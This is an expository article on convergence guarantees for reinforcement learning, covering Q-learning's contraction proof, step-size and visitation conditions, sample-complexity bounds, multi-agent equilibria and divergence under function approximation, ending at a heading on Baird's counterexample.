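# Convergence Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning: Single-Agent, Multi-Agent and Partially Observable Problems

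## The problems, the learners and what a convergence guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts how it acts next. Developers use reinforcement learning to train systems that play board games, steer robots around warehouses and trade in electronic markets. Nobody specifies the final behaviour in advance, so a basic question is where the learning will end up. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that a given learning rule, applied to a stated class of problems under stated conditions, will make the agent's estimates or behaviour approach a specified target. Such theorems exist for only some settings, and small changes to the setting matter a great deal.

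### One agent that sees the state

The simplest setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. The agent sees the current state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

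*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses the example of a Mars rover that has to drive back to its base. The rover can take a steep slope, which brings it home half the time (reward +10) and destroys it half the time (−10). Or it can take a longer route past two sites, A and then B. Each leg up to B gives a reward of −1, with some risk along the way of getting stuck (−3), and the last leg is safe and gives +10.

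The agent's objective is the expected value of the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite even if the process never stops. When no reward exceeds r_max, the return is at most r_max/(1 − γ). One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends after each step, so γ = 0.95 would describe a rover whose battery fails with probability 0.05 per move. The discount factor is part of the problem, not a setting of the algorithm, and changing it can change which choice is optimal. With γ = 0.95, the rover's best choice is the long way, worth 4.1 from the start. With γ = 0.5, the long way is worth slightly less than zero, so the steep slope, worth exactly zero, becomes optimal.

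The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the largest that any policy can achieve, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here T is the transition probability and R the reward. The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator, which replaces each entry in any table of action values with the expected reward plus the discounted best value of the next state. Q\* is the only table that this operator leaves unchanged. An agent that has Q\* can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

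Solving the equation directly requires T and R, which a learning agent usually lacks. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces them with experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) per state and action, and after each step it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "becomes". The term r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) is the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the current table. The bracketed term is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap to close.

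Take the rover with γ = 0.95, α = 0.1 and a table full of zeros. On a first successful trip by the long way, the entry for driving on from site A falls to −0.1, because the rover has seen only the cost of that leg, while the entry for driving on from site B rises to 1. On the second trip the target at site A is −1 + 0.95 × 1 = −0.05, and the entry there moves up from −0.1 to −0.095. The reward at the base has begun to affect an estimate one state earlier. The correct value at site A is 6.2, so there is a long way to go, and each correction along the way relies on other entries that are themselves still wrong. It is not obvious that this process settles anywhere. (For a finite MDP it does, under conditions that the next section takes apart.)

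The behaviour policy is the rule that picks actions while the agent gathers data. A common choice takes the action with the highest current value most of the time and a random one otherwise. For Q-learning, the behaviour policy only has to keep trying every action in every state and does not have to become optimal.

### Hidden states and other agents

Now hide the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) everything works as before, except that the agent receives an observation o whose probability depends on the state and the last action. A single observation is often not enough to act well, so the agent has to use its history. The exact way to do this is the belief state, the probability b(s) of each hidden state given everything observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

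b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the next state, and the factor O, the probability of the observation, reweights that prediction. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a two-room example. An object is equally likely to be in either room, and a sensor identifies the correct room 85% of the time. After one reading of "left", the belief that the object is in the left room is 0.85, and after two it is about 0.97. The agent needs to keep only its current belief, however long the history gets.

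Treating the belief as the state turns a POMDP into an MDP. But beliefs form a continuum, so a table can't have one row for each belief. Updating a belief also requires T and O, which the learner usually doesn't have. Even with both, Albrecht and colleagues point out that the exact update takes time and memory exponential in the number of variables that describe the state.

Practical learners therefore use a less demanding summary of the history, called an agent state. The designer chooses what it contains, such as the last four observations or the memory of a recurrent neural network. An agent state can omit information that matters. For example, a robot with a short field of view may have just passed an item that it can no longer see. If its agent state is only the current view, "item just out of sight" and "no item nearby" share one entry in its table, although the best action differs.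 The next reward then depends on facts outside the agent state, so the Markov property no longer holds for the agent state.

The other change is to add agents. In a Markov game (also called a stochastic game), all agents see the state and choose actions at the same time, and the joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward. The rewards may be identical (as in a team), sum to zero (as in chess) or have no fixed relation, in which case the game is called "general-sum". The simplest way to learn in a Markov game is independent learning, where each agent runs a single-agent rule such as Q-learning on its own observations, actions and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. That treatment is accurate as long as the others keep their policies fixed. Once they learn too, each agent's environment keeps changing, and the single-agent theorem no longer applies.

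A partially observable stochastic game, such as poker, has multiple agents, each with only its own observations. Beliefs are much harder to define here than with a single agent, because to predict the others, an agent must estimate what they have seen and how they act on it, as well as the hidden state.

| | State visible | State hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | MDP. Solution: a policy that is optimal in every state | POMDP. Solution: an optimal policy over beliefs or histories |
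| **Several agents** | Markov game. Solution: usually an equilibrium among policies | Partially observable stochastic game. Solution: usually an equilibrium among policies that each use one agent's own history |

### Why "optimal" gives way to "equilibrium"

The bottom row of the table uses a different word for a solution, and a game with one state and one step is enough to see why. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can stay on course or leave the road. Albrecht and colleagues give these rewards, with the row driver's first:

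| | Column stays | Column leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Row leaves** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The row driver's best action depends on what the other driver does. If the other stays, leaving is better (2 against 0), and if the other leaves, staying is better (7 against 6). So the row driver's actions have no definite value until the other driver's policy is fixed, and the same is true of the other driver's actions.

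A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver stays and the other leaves, for rewards of 7 and 2 respectively. In the third, each driver stays with probability 1/3 and expects a reward of about 4.67. An MDP may also have several optimal policies, but they all achieve the same values. The equilibria of Chicken give the drivers different expected rewards, so a proof that learning reaches an equilibrium does not establish how much reward each driver can expect.

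Suppose that a traffic light picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: only the row driver stays, only the column driver stays, or both leave. It shows each driver only their own action. Each driver's expected payoff is (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5, more than in the mixed equilibrium. A driver who ignores the light and commits in advance to a fixed action faces an opponent who stays a third of the time, and gets about 4.67 whichever action it is. The light therefore produces a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which is a possibly coordinated distribution over joint play from which no agent gains by committing in advance to its own policy. It is not a Nash equilibrium, which requires the drivers to randomize independently. If each independently stayed a third of the time, they would crash in one round out of nine, whereas under the light they never crash.

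A stricter notion, correlated equilibrium, requires that an agent have no reason to disobey even after seeing its own instruction. The two notions coincide in a one-step game with two actions per agent, such as Chicken, but can differ when agents have more actions.

Both concepts carry over to Markov games, with long-run values in place of single rewards. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) defines a joint policy as an ε-approximate CCE if no agent can raise its value by more than ε by switching to its best response. A Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which the agents randomise independently. Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards has a Nash equilibrium whose policies depend only on the current state, so the question is whether a learner reaches one.

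Neither concept guarantees a good outcome. If both drivers leave, each gets 6, which is more than with the traffic light. But either driver could gain 1 by staying while the other leaves, so this outcome is not an equilibrium of any of these kinds.

### The four parts of a guarantee

It helps to read any convergence theorem as having four parts, because people often quote the conclusion of a theorem and forget the rest.

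The first part of a convergence guarantee is the class of problems it covers. For tabular Q-learning, this class is finite MDPs with a discount factor below 1. A theorem about two-player zero-sum games does not cover games with three players, or games with two players whose interests partly overlap.

The convergence theorem for Q-learning also requires the behaviour policy to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes to shrink at the right speed. For each entry of the table, the step sizes must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A step size of 1/k at an entry's k-th update meets this condition, but a constant step size does not. Albrecht and colleagues note that practitioners commonly use a constant one anyway, because shrinking steps can make learning slow. That is a sensible engineering choice, but the theorem does not cover it.

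The third part is the target, which may be the optimal values, a Nash equilibrium, a CCE or merely a fixed point. A fixed point is a set of estimates that the rule stops changing, and those estimates need not be any good. If the target is approximate, policies from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating need not be close to an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues construct a game whose only Nash equilibrium pays each agent 100. The game also has a pair of policies that pays each agent 1 and from which neither can gain more than 1 by deviating, so the pair is an approximate Nash equilibrium with ε = 1. This would remain true however much the 100 were raised.

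Finally, a guarantee specifies a mode of convergence. The classical result for Q-learning holds almost surely in the limit, meaning that with probability 1 the estimates approach Q\* as the number of updates goes to infinity. This alone does not bound the error after any finite number of steps. A finite-sample guarantee is more useful because it states how many samples are enough for the policy to be within ε of the target with high probability. Daskalakis and colleagues give guarantees of this kind. Their agents start without knowing the transition probabilities or rewards and can only play and observe. Each run stops after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, or about 460 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, because later rewards contribute little.

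With several agents, the mode of convergence also specifies whether the policies themselves converge or only their average does. Last-iterate convergence means that the policies in use at the end of training approach the target. Average convergence means that the average of all the policies used during training does. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors plays rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeats. The average is one third each, which is exactly the Nash equilibrium policy, but at every moment the player is using a policy that an opponent could beat every time. Fictitious play, a learning rule in which each agent best-responds to the others' past action frequencies, behaves similarly. Its policy at any moment is a single definite action, so it can't settle on a random mixture, although in certain games its action frequencies do converge to an equilibrium. For some other rules, the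 average approaches the set of CCEs but may keep moving within it without settling on a point.

The difference matters in practice because a developer who deploys the final policy deploys the last iterate, which a theorem about averages doesn't cover. A training curve doesn't show which mode of convergence occurred, and rewards that have levelled off don't establish that the policies have reached a solution. Garrido-Merchán makes a stronger claim about matching pennies, a two-action relative of rock-paper-scissors whose only equilibrium is random. A learner that can't randomize can't represent that equilibrium, so a flat curve is a sign of cycling.

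A guarantee can also be missing because the target takes too long to compute. A problem is called PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Problems such as finding a Nash equilibrium always have a solution, but nobody has a method that finds one in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem), and few researchers expect one. A learning rule that always reached a Nash equilibrium quickly would be such a method, so the hardness applies to every possible learning rule. Because it concerns only speed in the worst case, a rule may still converge slowly, or converge quickly in special classes such as two-player zero-sum matrix games, which linear programming solves in polynomial time.

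## Why tabular Q-learning converges in a fully observed MDP

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave the first full proof that tabular Q-learning converges to Q\* with probability 1 in a finite MDP with bounded rewards. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and that the step sizes for each table entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

Tabular Q-learning converges because the Bellman operator brings any table closer to Q\*, and each Q-learning update is a small, noisy step towards the table that the operator would produce. The conditions on visits and step sizes ensure that the steps add up while the noise averages out.

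In a two-state example, the action "stay" in state A gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in A, while "go" gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B. B has a single action, which gives a reward of 2 and leaves the agent in B. With γ = 0.9, the value of B is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so "go" is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying once and then going is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. Going at once is therefore the best choice, by a margin of 0.8.

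### The Bellman operator is a contraction

Write H for the Bellman operator and ‖Q − Q′‖ for the largest difference between corresponding entries of two tables. Apply H to both tables and compare the results for one state and action. The expected rewards are the same, so they cancel, and only the discounted values of the next state remain:

|(HQ)(s, a) − (HQ′)(s, a)| ≤ γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) |max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − max_a′ Q′(s′, a′)| ≤ γ ‖Q − Q′‖

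The last step holds because if no entry differs by more than d, the two maxima can't differ by more than d either, and an average of such differences is also at most d. So after applying H, the largest difference is at most γ times what it was before, which makes H a contraction.

A contraction has exactly one fixed point. If there were two, at distance d, applying H would leave both unchanged, so d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0. A fixed point exists because applying H repeatedly changes the table by geometrically shrinking amounts, so the tables converge to a limit (Banach's fixed-point theorem). Since Q\* is the fixed point, k applications of H reduce the largest error to at most γ^k times its starting value.

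If the example starts from a table of zeros, the largest error is 20. Exact sweeps, which apply H to all three entries at once, give the following:

| Sweeps | B | "go" in A | "stay" in A | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 3.42 | 2.71 | 14.58 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 4.88 | 4.08 | 13.12 |
| 38 | 19.64 | 17.64 | 16.84 | 0.36 |

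An agent that picks the action with the higher entry is sure to pick correctly once every error is below 0.4, half the margin between the actions. The bound 20 × 0.9^k first drops below 0.4 at k = 38, but the table ranks the actions correctly from the third sweep, when its values are still far too low. From the fourth sweep on, all three entries are too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the comparison. The bound is pessimistic here because it has to allow for one entry being too high while the other is too low.

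The argument requires γ < 1. With γ = 1, the value of B would be infinite. Even when the values are finite, the fixed point may not be unique. For example, if an action gives a reward of 0 and returns to the same state, its equation becomes Q = Q, which every number satisfies.

It also needs the right measure of distance. Suppose that only the entry for B is wrong, by 1. After one sweep, the entries for B and "go" are both wrong by 0.9. The largest error has shrunk, but the ordinary Euclidean length of the error has grown from 1 to about 1.27. With a table this does no harm, since the proof can simply use the largest error. (It starts to matter with function approximation, which usually fits a squared error.)

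### Each update is a noisy step

Q-learning works from one sampled reward and one sampled next state instead of the full HQ. Its update for the pair (s, a) can be rewritten as:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ (HQ)(s, a) − Q(s, a) + w ], where w = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − (HQ)(s, a)

The term w is the noise, the gap between the sampled target and its expected value. In the example, w is always zero because nothing is random. If the reward at B were instead 0 or 4 with equal probability, the optimal values would stay the same, but each update at B would have noise of −2 or +2.

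Given the whole past and the current state and action, w has mean zero, because the environment draws s′ and r from distributions that depend only on s and a, and (HQ)(s, a) is the average of the target over those distributions. The proof uses the Markov property here. If the next state also depended on something that the table doesn't record, the average target would vary with the history, and no single operator H would give that average.

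The noise must also stay bounded. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) shows this by a short induction. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every entry start between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Each new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and the target, and the target is at most 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ), so every entry stays in that range.

Q-learning's estimates can be biased even when the noise has mean zero, because the target contains a maximum over estimates, and the maximum of several noisy numbers tends to be too high. If two actions are both worth 10 and their table entries are independently 9 or 11 with equal probability, the larger entry averages 10.5. The contraction removes this bias in the limit, but learning takes more samples because of it.

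### What the step sizes do

Each update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old entry. If the step sizes have a finite sum, the product of those fractions doesn't go to zero, so part of the initial error never disappears. In the noiseless version of B, the target depends on the entry being updated, so each update multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 − γ) = 1 − 0.1α. With step size 1/(k + 1)² at the k-th update, the estimate rises from 0 and levels off at about 1.3 instead of reaching the correct value of 20.

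The condition on the squares controls the noise. An update with step size α adds noise with variance proportional to α², so a finite sum of squares keeps the total variance finite. If the reward at B is 0 or 4 at random and the step size is a constant 0.1, the estimate keeps fluctuating around 20, with a long-run standard deviation of about 1.4. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026), a survey of this kind of analysis, gives the general pattern for contractions with independent noise. With a small constant step size, the bound on the mean squared error has one term that shrinks geometrically and another, proportional to α, that remains.

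The condition on the squares is sufficient but not always needed. Chen and Maguluri's bound also goes to zero for step sizes that decay like 1/√k, whose squares sum to infinity. However, their bound is on the average squared error, while the classical theorem guarantees convergence in almost every individual run.

Schedules that meet both conditions can still perform very differently. The table gives the number of updates that B's error needs to fall from 20 to 1, without noise:

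| Step size at the k-th update | Classical conditions | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(k + 1)² | Sum is finite, so they fail | Never gets there |
| 1/k | Hold | About 5 trillion |
| 1/k^0.8 | Hold | About 15,000 |
| 1/(1 + 0.1k) | Hold | 190 |
| 0.1 throughout | Squares sum to infinity, so they fail | 299 |

With a step size of 1/k, the error shrinks only like k^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many updates. The schedule 1/(1 + 0.1k) slows the step size's decay by the factor 1 − γ, and the error is then exactly 20/(1 + 0.1k). The limit theorem covers both schedules, but the choice between them greatly affects the error after a finite number of updates.

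### Every pair has to keep coming up

Suppose the agent in the example always picks the higher entry and breaks the initial tie in favour of "stay". The first reward raises "stay" above zero, so the agent never tries "go" and never learns that it is better. The entry for "stay" converges to 10, the value of staying for ever, and the entry for "go" remains at 0 instead of 18.

If the agent does choose "go", it can never return to A. No behaviour policy can therefore visit every pair infinitely often in one continuous run of this MDP. The experimenter has to keep restarting the agent in A, which the original theorem allows because Watkins and Dayan don't require the transitions to form a continuous sequence. They also remark that no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy under weaker visitation conditions, because the agent may not have enough data to determine the value of a pair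 it stops trying.

*A Lyapunov Theory for Finite-Sample Guarantees of Asynchronous Q-Learning and TD-Learning Variants* (Chen, Maguluri and colleagues, 2021) includes how often each state-action pair is visited in the operator. If the pair (s, a) is visited in a fraction p of steps, the average update moves its entry towards p(HQ)(s, a) + (1 − p)Q(s, a). This averaged operator is still a contraction with fixed point Q\*, but its factor is 1 − p(1 − γ), where p is the fraction for the least-visited pair. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, the factor is 0.999 instead of 0.9. With p = 0, the factor is 1, so the operator is no longer a contraction and any value of the unvisited entry is consistent with the data.

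*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) combines the conditions on visits and step sizes by summing the step sizes only over the visits to each state-action pair. Since no step size exceeds 1, an infinite sum requires infinitely many visits. But visiting a pair infinitely often doesn't guarantee an infinite sum if the step size depends on the total time t. For example, if the step size is 1/t and the agent visits a pair at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the pair's step sizes sum to only 2. A separate counter for each pair avoids this problem, because the pair's k-th visit then gets step size 1/k regardless of when it happens.

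### How the parts combine

Suppose that at some point no entry is wrong by more than D. By the contraction property, the average of every target is then within γD of its optimal value. Each entry keeps receiving updates whose step sizes sum to infinity, so the influence of its old value fades, and the noise averages out because the squared step sizes have a finite sum. After some finite time, every error is therefore below, say, (1 + γ)D/2. The same argument then applies to this smaller bound, and repeating it indefinitely shows that the errors go to zero. For γ = 0.9, each round reduces the bound by 5%, so a hundred rounds bring the errors below 0.6% of D.

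The general theory of such schemes is called stochastic approximation. It concerns iterations that look for a fixed point of an operator when only noisy evaluations of it are available. Recent proofs compress the argument into one inequality about a smooth measure z of the squared distance to Q\*:

E[z_{n+1} | past] ≤ (1 − cα_n) z_n + Cα_n²

Here c and C are positive constants. The first term comes from the contraction, which shrinks z, and the second comes from noise and finite steps, which can increase it. The Robbins–Siegmund theorem then implies that z goes to zero with probability 1, provided that the step sizes meet the two classical conditions. The measure has to be smooth because the argument uses its gradient. The largest error isn't smooth where two entries tie for largest, so Chen and Maguluri replace it with a slightly rounded version.

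### Two early proofs

Watkins outlined a proof in his 1989 thesis. The 1992 version builds an artificial MDP, the action-replay process, from the agent's recorded experience, rather than using the contraction argument in this form. Regehr and Ayoub give a modern account of that proof.

Each past transition can be written on a card, and the cards stacked with the latest on top. The stack defines a decision process. When action a is taken in state s, the process searches down the stack for the most recent card on which the agent took a in s. With probability equal to the step size used for that transition, it accepts the card, gives the card's reward and moves to the card's next state, from where it can use only the cards further down. Otherwise it keeps searching. If the cards run out, the process ends with no further reward.

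The Q-learning table at time t contains exactly the optimal action values of this card game when it is played from the top of the stack at time t. As the stack grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real MDP, again because of the two step-size conditions. The game's optimal action values therefore approach Q\*, and so does the table.

In 1994 Tsitsiklis and, separately, Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh connected Q-learning to stochastic approximation. Their approach explains more because it isolates the properties that convergence depends on, which are a contraction in the largest error, noise with mean zero, and enough visits to each state-action pair. A different learning rule with the same properties converges for the same reason, and if a change to the setting removes one of them, it is easy to see where the proof fails.

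### How many samples it takes

Finite-sample bounds for Q-learning depend most strongly on the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Most of this theory starts with the synchronous setting, in which a simulator provides one fresh sample for every state and action in each round. Even-Dar and Mansour's 2003 bound for this setting grows exponentially in the effective horizon when the step size is 1/t, as happened with state B above. When the step size is 1/t^ω, for an exponent ω between 1/2 and 1, the bound grows polynomially, and ω = 0.8 gives the best dependence on the horizon.

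Later work replaced 1/t with the rescaled step size 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) and reached a bound proportional to 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²), where ε is the permitted error in any entry. Li and colleagues then lowered the power from 5 to 4 and proved that for Q-learning it can't go lower. Their comparison of the results translates into the following orders of magnitude. The figures are samples per state-action pair for rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, without constants and logarithmic factors:

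| Result | Growth | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and Mansour, step size 1/t | 2^(1/(1−γ)) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 10⁹ | 10⁴⁰ |
| Even-Dar and Mansour, step size 1/t^0.8 | 1/((1−γ)⁵ε^2.5) | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹² |
| Best bound before Li and colleagues | 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 10⁷ | 10¹² |
| Li and colleagues | 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
| Lower limit for any method | 1/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10⁵ | 10⁸ |

These are worst-case figures, and many problems are easier. Part of the growth comes from holding ε fixed while the range of values grows up to 1/(1 − γ). If the allowed error is instead 10% of that range, the bound of Li and colleagues still grows a thousandfold, from 10⁴ at γ = 0.9 to 10⁷ at γ = 0.99.

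Small errors in the Q-table can cause a much larger loss in return. If every entry is within ε of its optimal value, the greedy policy may choose an action that is worse than the best by up to 2ε in each state, and the total discounted loss can reach 2ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is a loss of up to 20 when the maximum possible return is 100.

The gap between the power of 4 and the power of 3 comes from the maximum in the target. To prove this, Li and colleagues construct an MDP with four states, one of which has two identical actions. Each action gives a reward of 1 and usually leaves the agent where it is, but occasionally sends it to a state where it never receives a reward again. Q-learning takes the larger of two noisy estimates of the same value, which is too high on average, and uses it in later targets. If every state has only one action, there is no maximum, and the same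 kind of update reaches the lower limit.

Other methods do reach the limit when there is a choice of actions. One estimates the transition probabilities from counts and solves the resulting MDP. Another, variance-reduced Q-learning, periodically freezes a reference table, estimates its Bellman update from a large batch of samples, and uses further samples only to estimate the remaining difference. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) proves the power of 3 for this method when the data come from a single run and ε is small enough.

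An agent without a simulator usually has to learn from a single run. It updates only the entry for the current state and action, so the rarest pair limits how fast Q-learning converges. Qu and Wierman (2020), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, bound the error in this setting for a fixed behaviour policy. They use step sizes h/(t + t₀) and require h to be at least 2/(σ(1 − γ)), where σ is a lower bound on how often each pair comes up. If σ = 0.005 and γ = 0.9, then h must be at least 4,000. Under their bound, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows with the fifth power of the effective horizon, but with a much smaller h the growth can again be exponential.

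Li and colleagues improve this to:

1/(μ_min (1 − γ)⁴ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min (1 − γ))

Here μ_min is the long-run fraction of steps spent on the rarest pair, and t_mix is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the agent's state hardly depends on where it started. The second term covers the warm-up period and barely depends on ε. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and the rarest pair taking up 0.1% of the steps, the first term is around 10⁹ steps. Better exploration can greatly reduce this figure, but in an MDP with a thousand pairs μ_min can't exceed 0.001 under any policy.

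### When the behaviour policy changes

The single-run bounds above assume that the behaviour policy stays fixed, but in practice it usually depends on the current Q-table. The classical limit theorem still applies in that case, under its usual conditions. Convergence rates are harder to prove, because the process that generates the data changes with every update.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, prove what they believe to be the first such rate for a softmax policy with added random exploration. The agent picks an action uniformly at random with a small fixed probability, and otherwise picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The step sizes depend on total time, so the algorithm doesn't need to count visits to each state-action pair. When the step sizes decay like 1/t^0.8, the mean squared error falls almost as fast as 1/t^0.6.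 Because the theorem leaves the constants unspecified, it can't be used to calculate how much training is needed to reach a given error.

The guarantee also applies only to the value estimates, not to the agent's behaviour during training. In the A/B example, even with perfectly correct values, the softmax rule picks "go" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), about 69%, so the agent still chooses the worse action, "stay", almost a third of the time. To always choose the better action, it has to switch to the greedy policy after training.

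### Without a discount factor

For a task that runs indefinitely, a designer may care about the average reward per step and have no reason to favour early rewards. Let g be the best achievable average. The Bellman equation becomes:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − g + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

where r(s, a) is the expected reward. The entries now measure how much better or worse a start is than the long-run average. In the example g = 2, since the agent can go to B and stay there. The equation for B is then Q = 2 − 2 + Q, which holds for any number c. The other entries are c − 2 for "go" and c − 3 for "stay". The right action is still clear, but there are infinitely many solutions, one for each c, and so the operator can't be a contraction in the largest error.

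A common remedy replaces the unknown g in the update with the table's own entry for a fixed reference pair. If the reference is B, its entry must equal g at a solution, which forces c = 2. The proof must then use a distance that ignores a constant added to every entry, such as the gap between the largest and smallest differences. Chen and Maguluri extend their framework to operators that contract only in such a "seminorm". With a discount, contraction follows from the equation alone, but here it requires assumptions about how the states connect, because if the agent can get trapped in different parts of the MDP, the best average may depend on where it starts.

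Some published proofs in this area have been flawed. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) reports that Wan and colleagues, in their 2021 work on average-reward algorithms, found that an earlier peer-reviewed paper had given only a pseudoproof of their main result. He also mentions a published theorem on another type of reinforcement learning algorithm that its authors later withdrew in an erratum as entirely wrong.

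### Machine-checked proofs

Zhang responds by checking every step with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if each inference follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Several earlier projects had verified parts of the argument. *CertRL* (2020) verified that exact sweeps converge, which is the contraction argument without sampling. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) verified Dvoretzky's general theorem on noisy iterations.

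Zhang used the proof assistant Lean 4 to complete the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges on data from a single run. The theorem covers a finite MDP with a fixed behaviour policy. Under that policy, the agent must be able to reach any state-action pair from any other and must not cycle through them with a fixed period. If the step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1, the table converges to Q\* with probability 1.

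The range of ν is limited by the method of proof, not by Q-learning itself. A conventional proof exists for ν = 1, and for independent samples Zhang verified convergence under any step sizes that meet the classical conditions. His step sizes depend on the total number of time steps, as in most modern implementations, so he couldn't assume that the step sizes for each state-action pair sum to infinity. He notes that the result would have followed easily from Dvoretzky's theorem if he had counted visits to each pair separately.

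Much of the work went into facts that a textbook would state in one line. For example, a formula for the expected update some number of steps ahead, given the past, took about 1,000 lines of code, a tenth of the project.

The verified theorem is narrower than the one from 1992. It doesn't apply to the A/B example, because the agent can't return from B to A and the theorem doesn't cover restarts. It gives no convergence rate, although Zhang expects rates to be straightforward to add. It also excludes behaviour policies that change with the table, and he expects that covering them would require major changes to the framework.

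## What is lost when a table gives way to function approximation

Even with one agent and a fully visible state, the convergence theorem for Q-learning needs a table, and many problems are too big for one. Go has more positions than any computer can store, and a robot's joint angles are continuous. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable weights, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. In the linear version, the designer describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers x(s, a), called features, and the estimate is the weighted sum Q_w(s, a) = w · x(s, a). The Q-learning update becomes:

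w ← w + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q_w(s′, a′) − Q_w(s, a) ] x(s, a)

Linear function approximation reduces to the tabular update rule if each state-action pair has a single feature of its own. Once pairs share weights, correcting one estimate changes others, and the tabular convergence proof no longer applies.

### How fitting can undo the contraction

A Bellman step still shrinks the largest error. But the weights usually can't represent the resulting values exactly, so the learner has to fit the nearest values they can represent, typically by least squares. A least-squares fit doesn't control the largest error and can increase it by more than the Bellman step reduced it.

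Two states and one weight are enough to show this. State 1 gives a reward of −0.8 and leads to state 2, which gives a reward of 0.2 and leads back to itself. There is only one action. With γ = 0.9 the true values are 1 and 2. The learner estimates the values as w and 2w, so w = 1 is exactly right. Start from w = 0, apply the Bellman operator, and fit w to the result with equal weight on both states:

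| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Start, w = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After the Bellman step | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| After the fit, w = −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.16 | 2.16 |

The Bellman step reduces the largest error by 10%, as the theory guarantees, but the fit then increases it by 20%. Each round therefore multiplies the error in w by 1.08, and after 100 rounds w is about −2,200. In general the factor is 6γ/5, so w diverges whenever γ exceeds 5/6. Small incremental updates that alternate between the two states diverge above the same threshold.

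The equal weighting matters because, at γ = 0.9, w diverges only if more than a third of the updates come from state 1. An agent that simply ran this process would visit state 1 once and then stay in state 2, so w would converge to 1.

*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) uses an argument from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that explains the difference. When the data come from the policy under evaluation, the next state-action pair has, in the long run, the same distribution as the current one. Errors in the next estimates therefore have the same mean square as errors in the current ones, and the discount makes them smaller. In the example with equal weighting, an error of e in w produces current errors of e and 2e, with a mean square of 2.5e². Both successors are state 2, so the errors in the next estimates have a mean square of 4e²,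 and the discount is too weak to compensate.

### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

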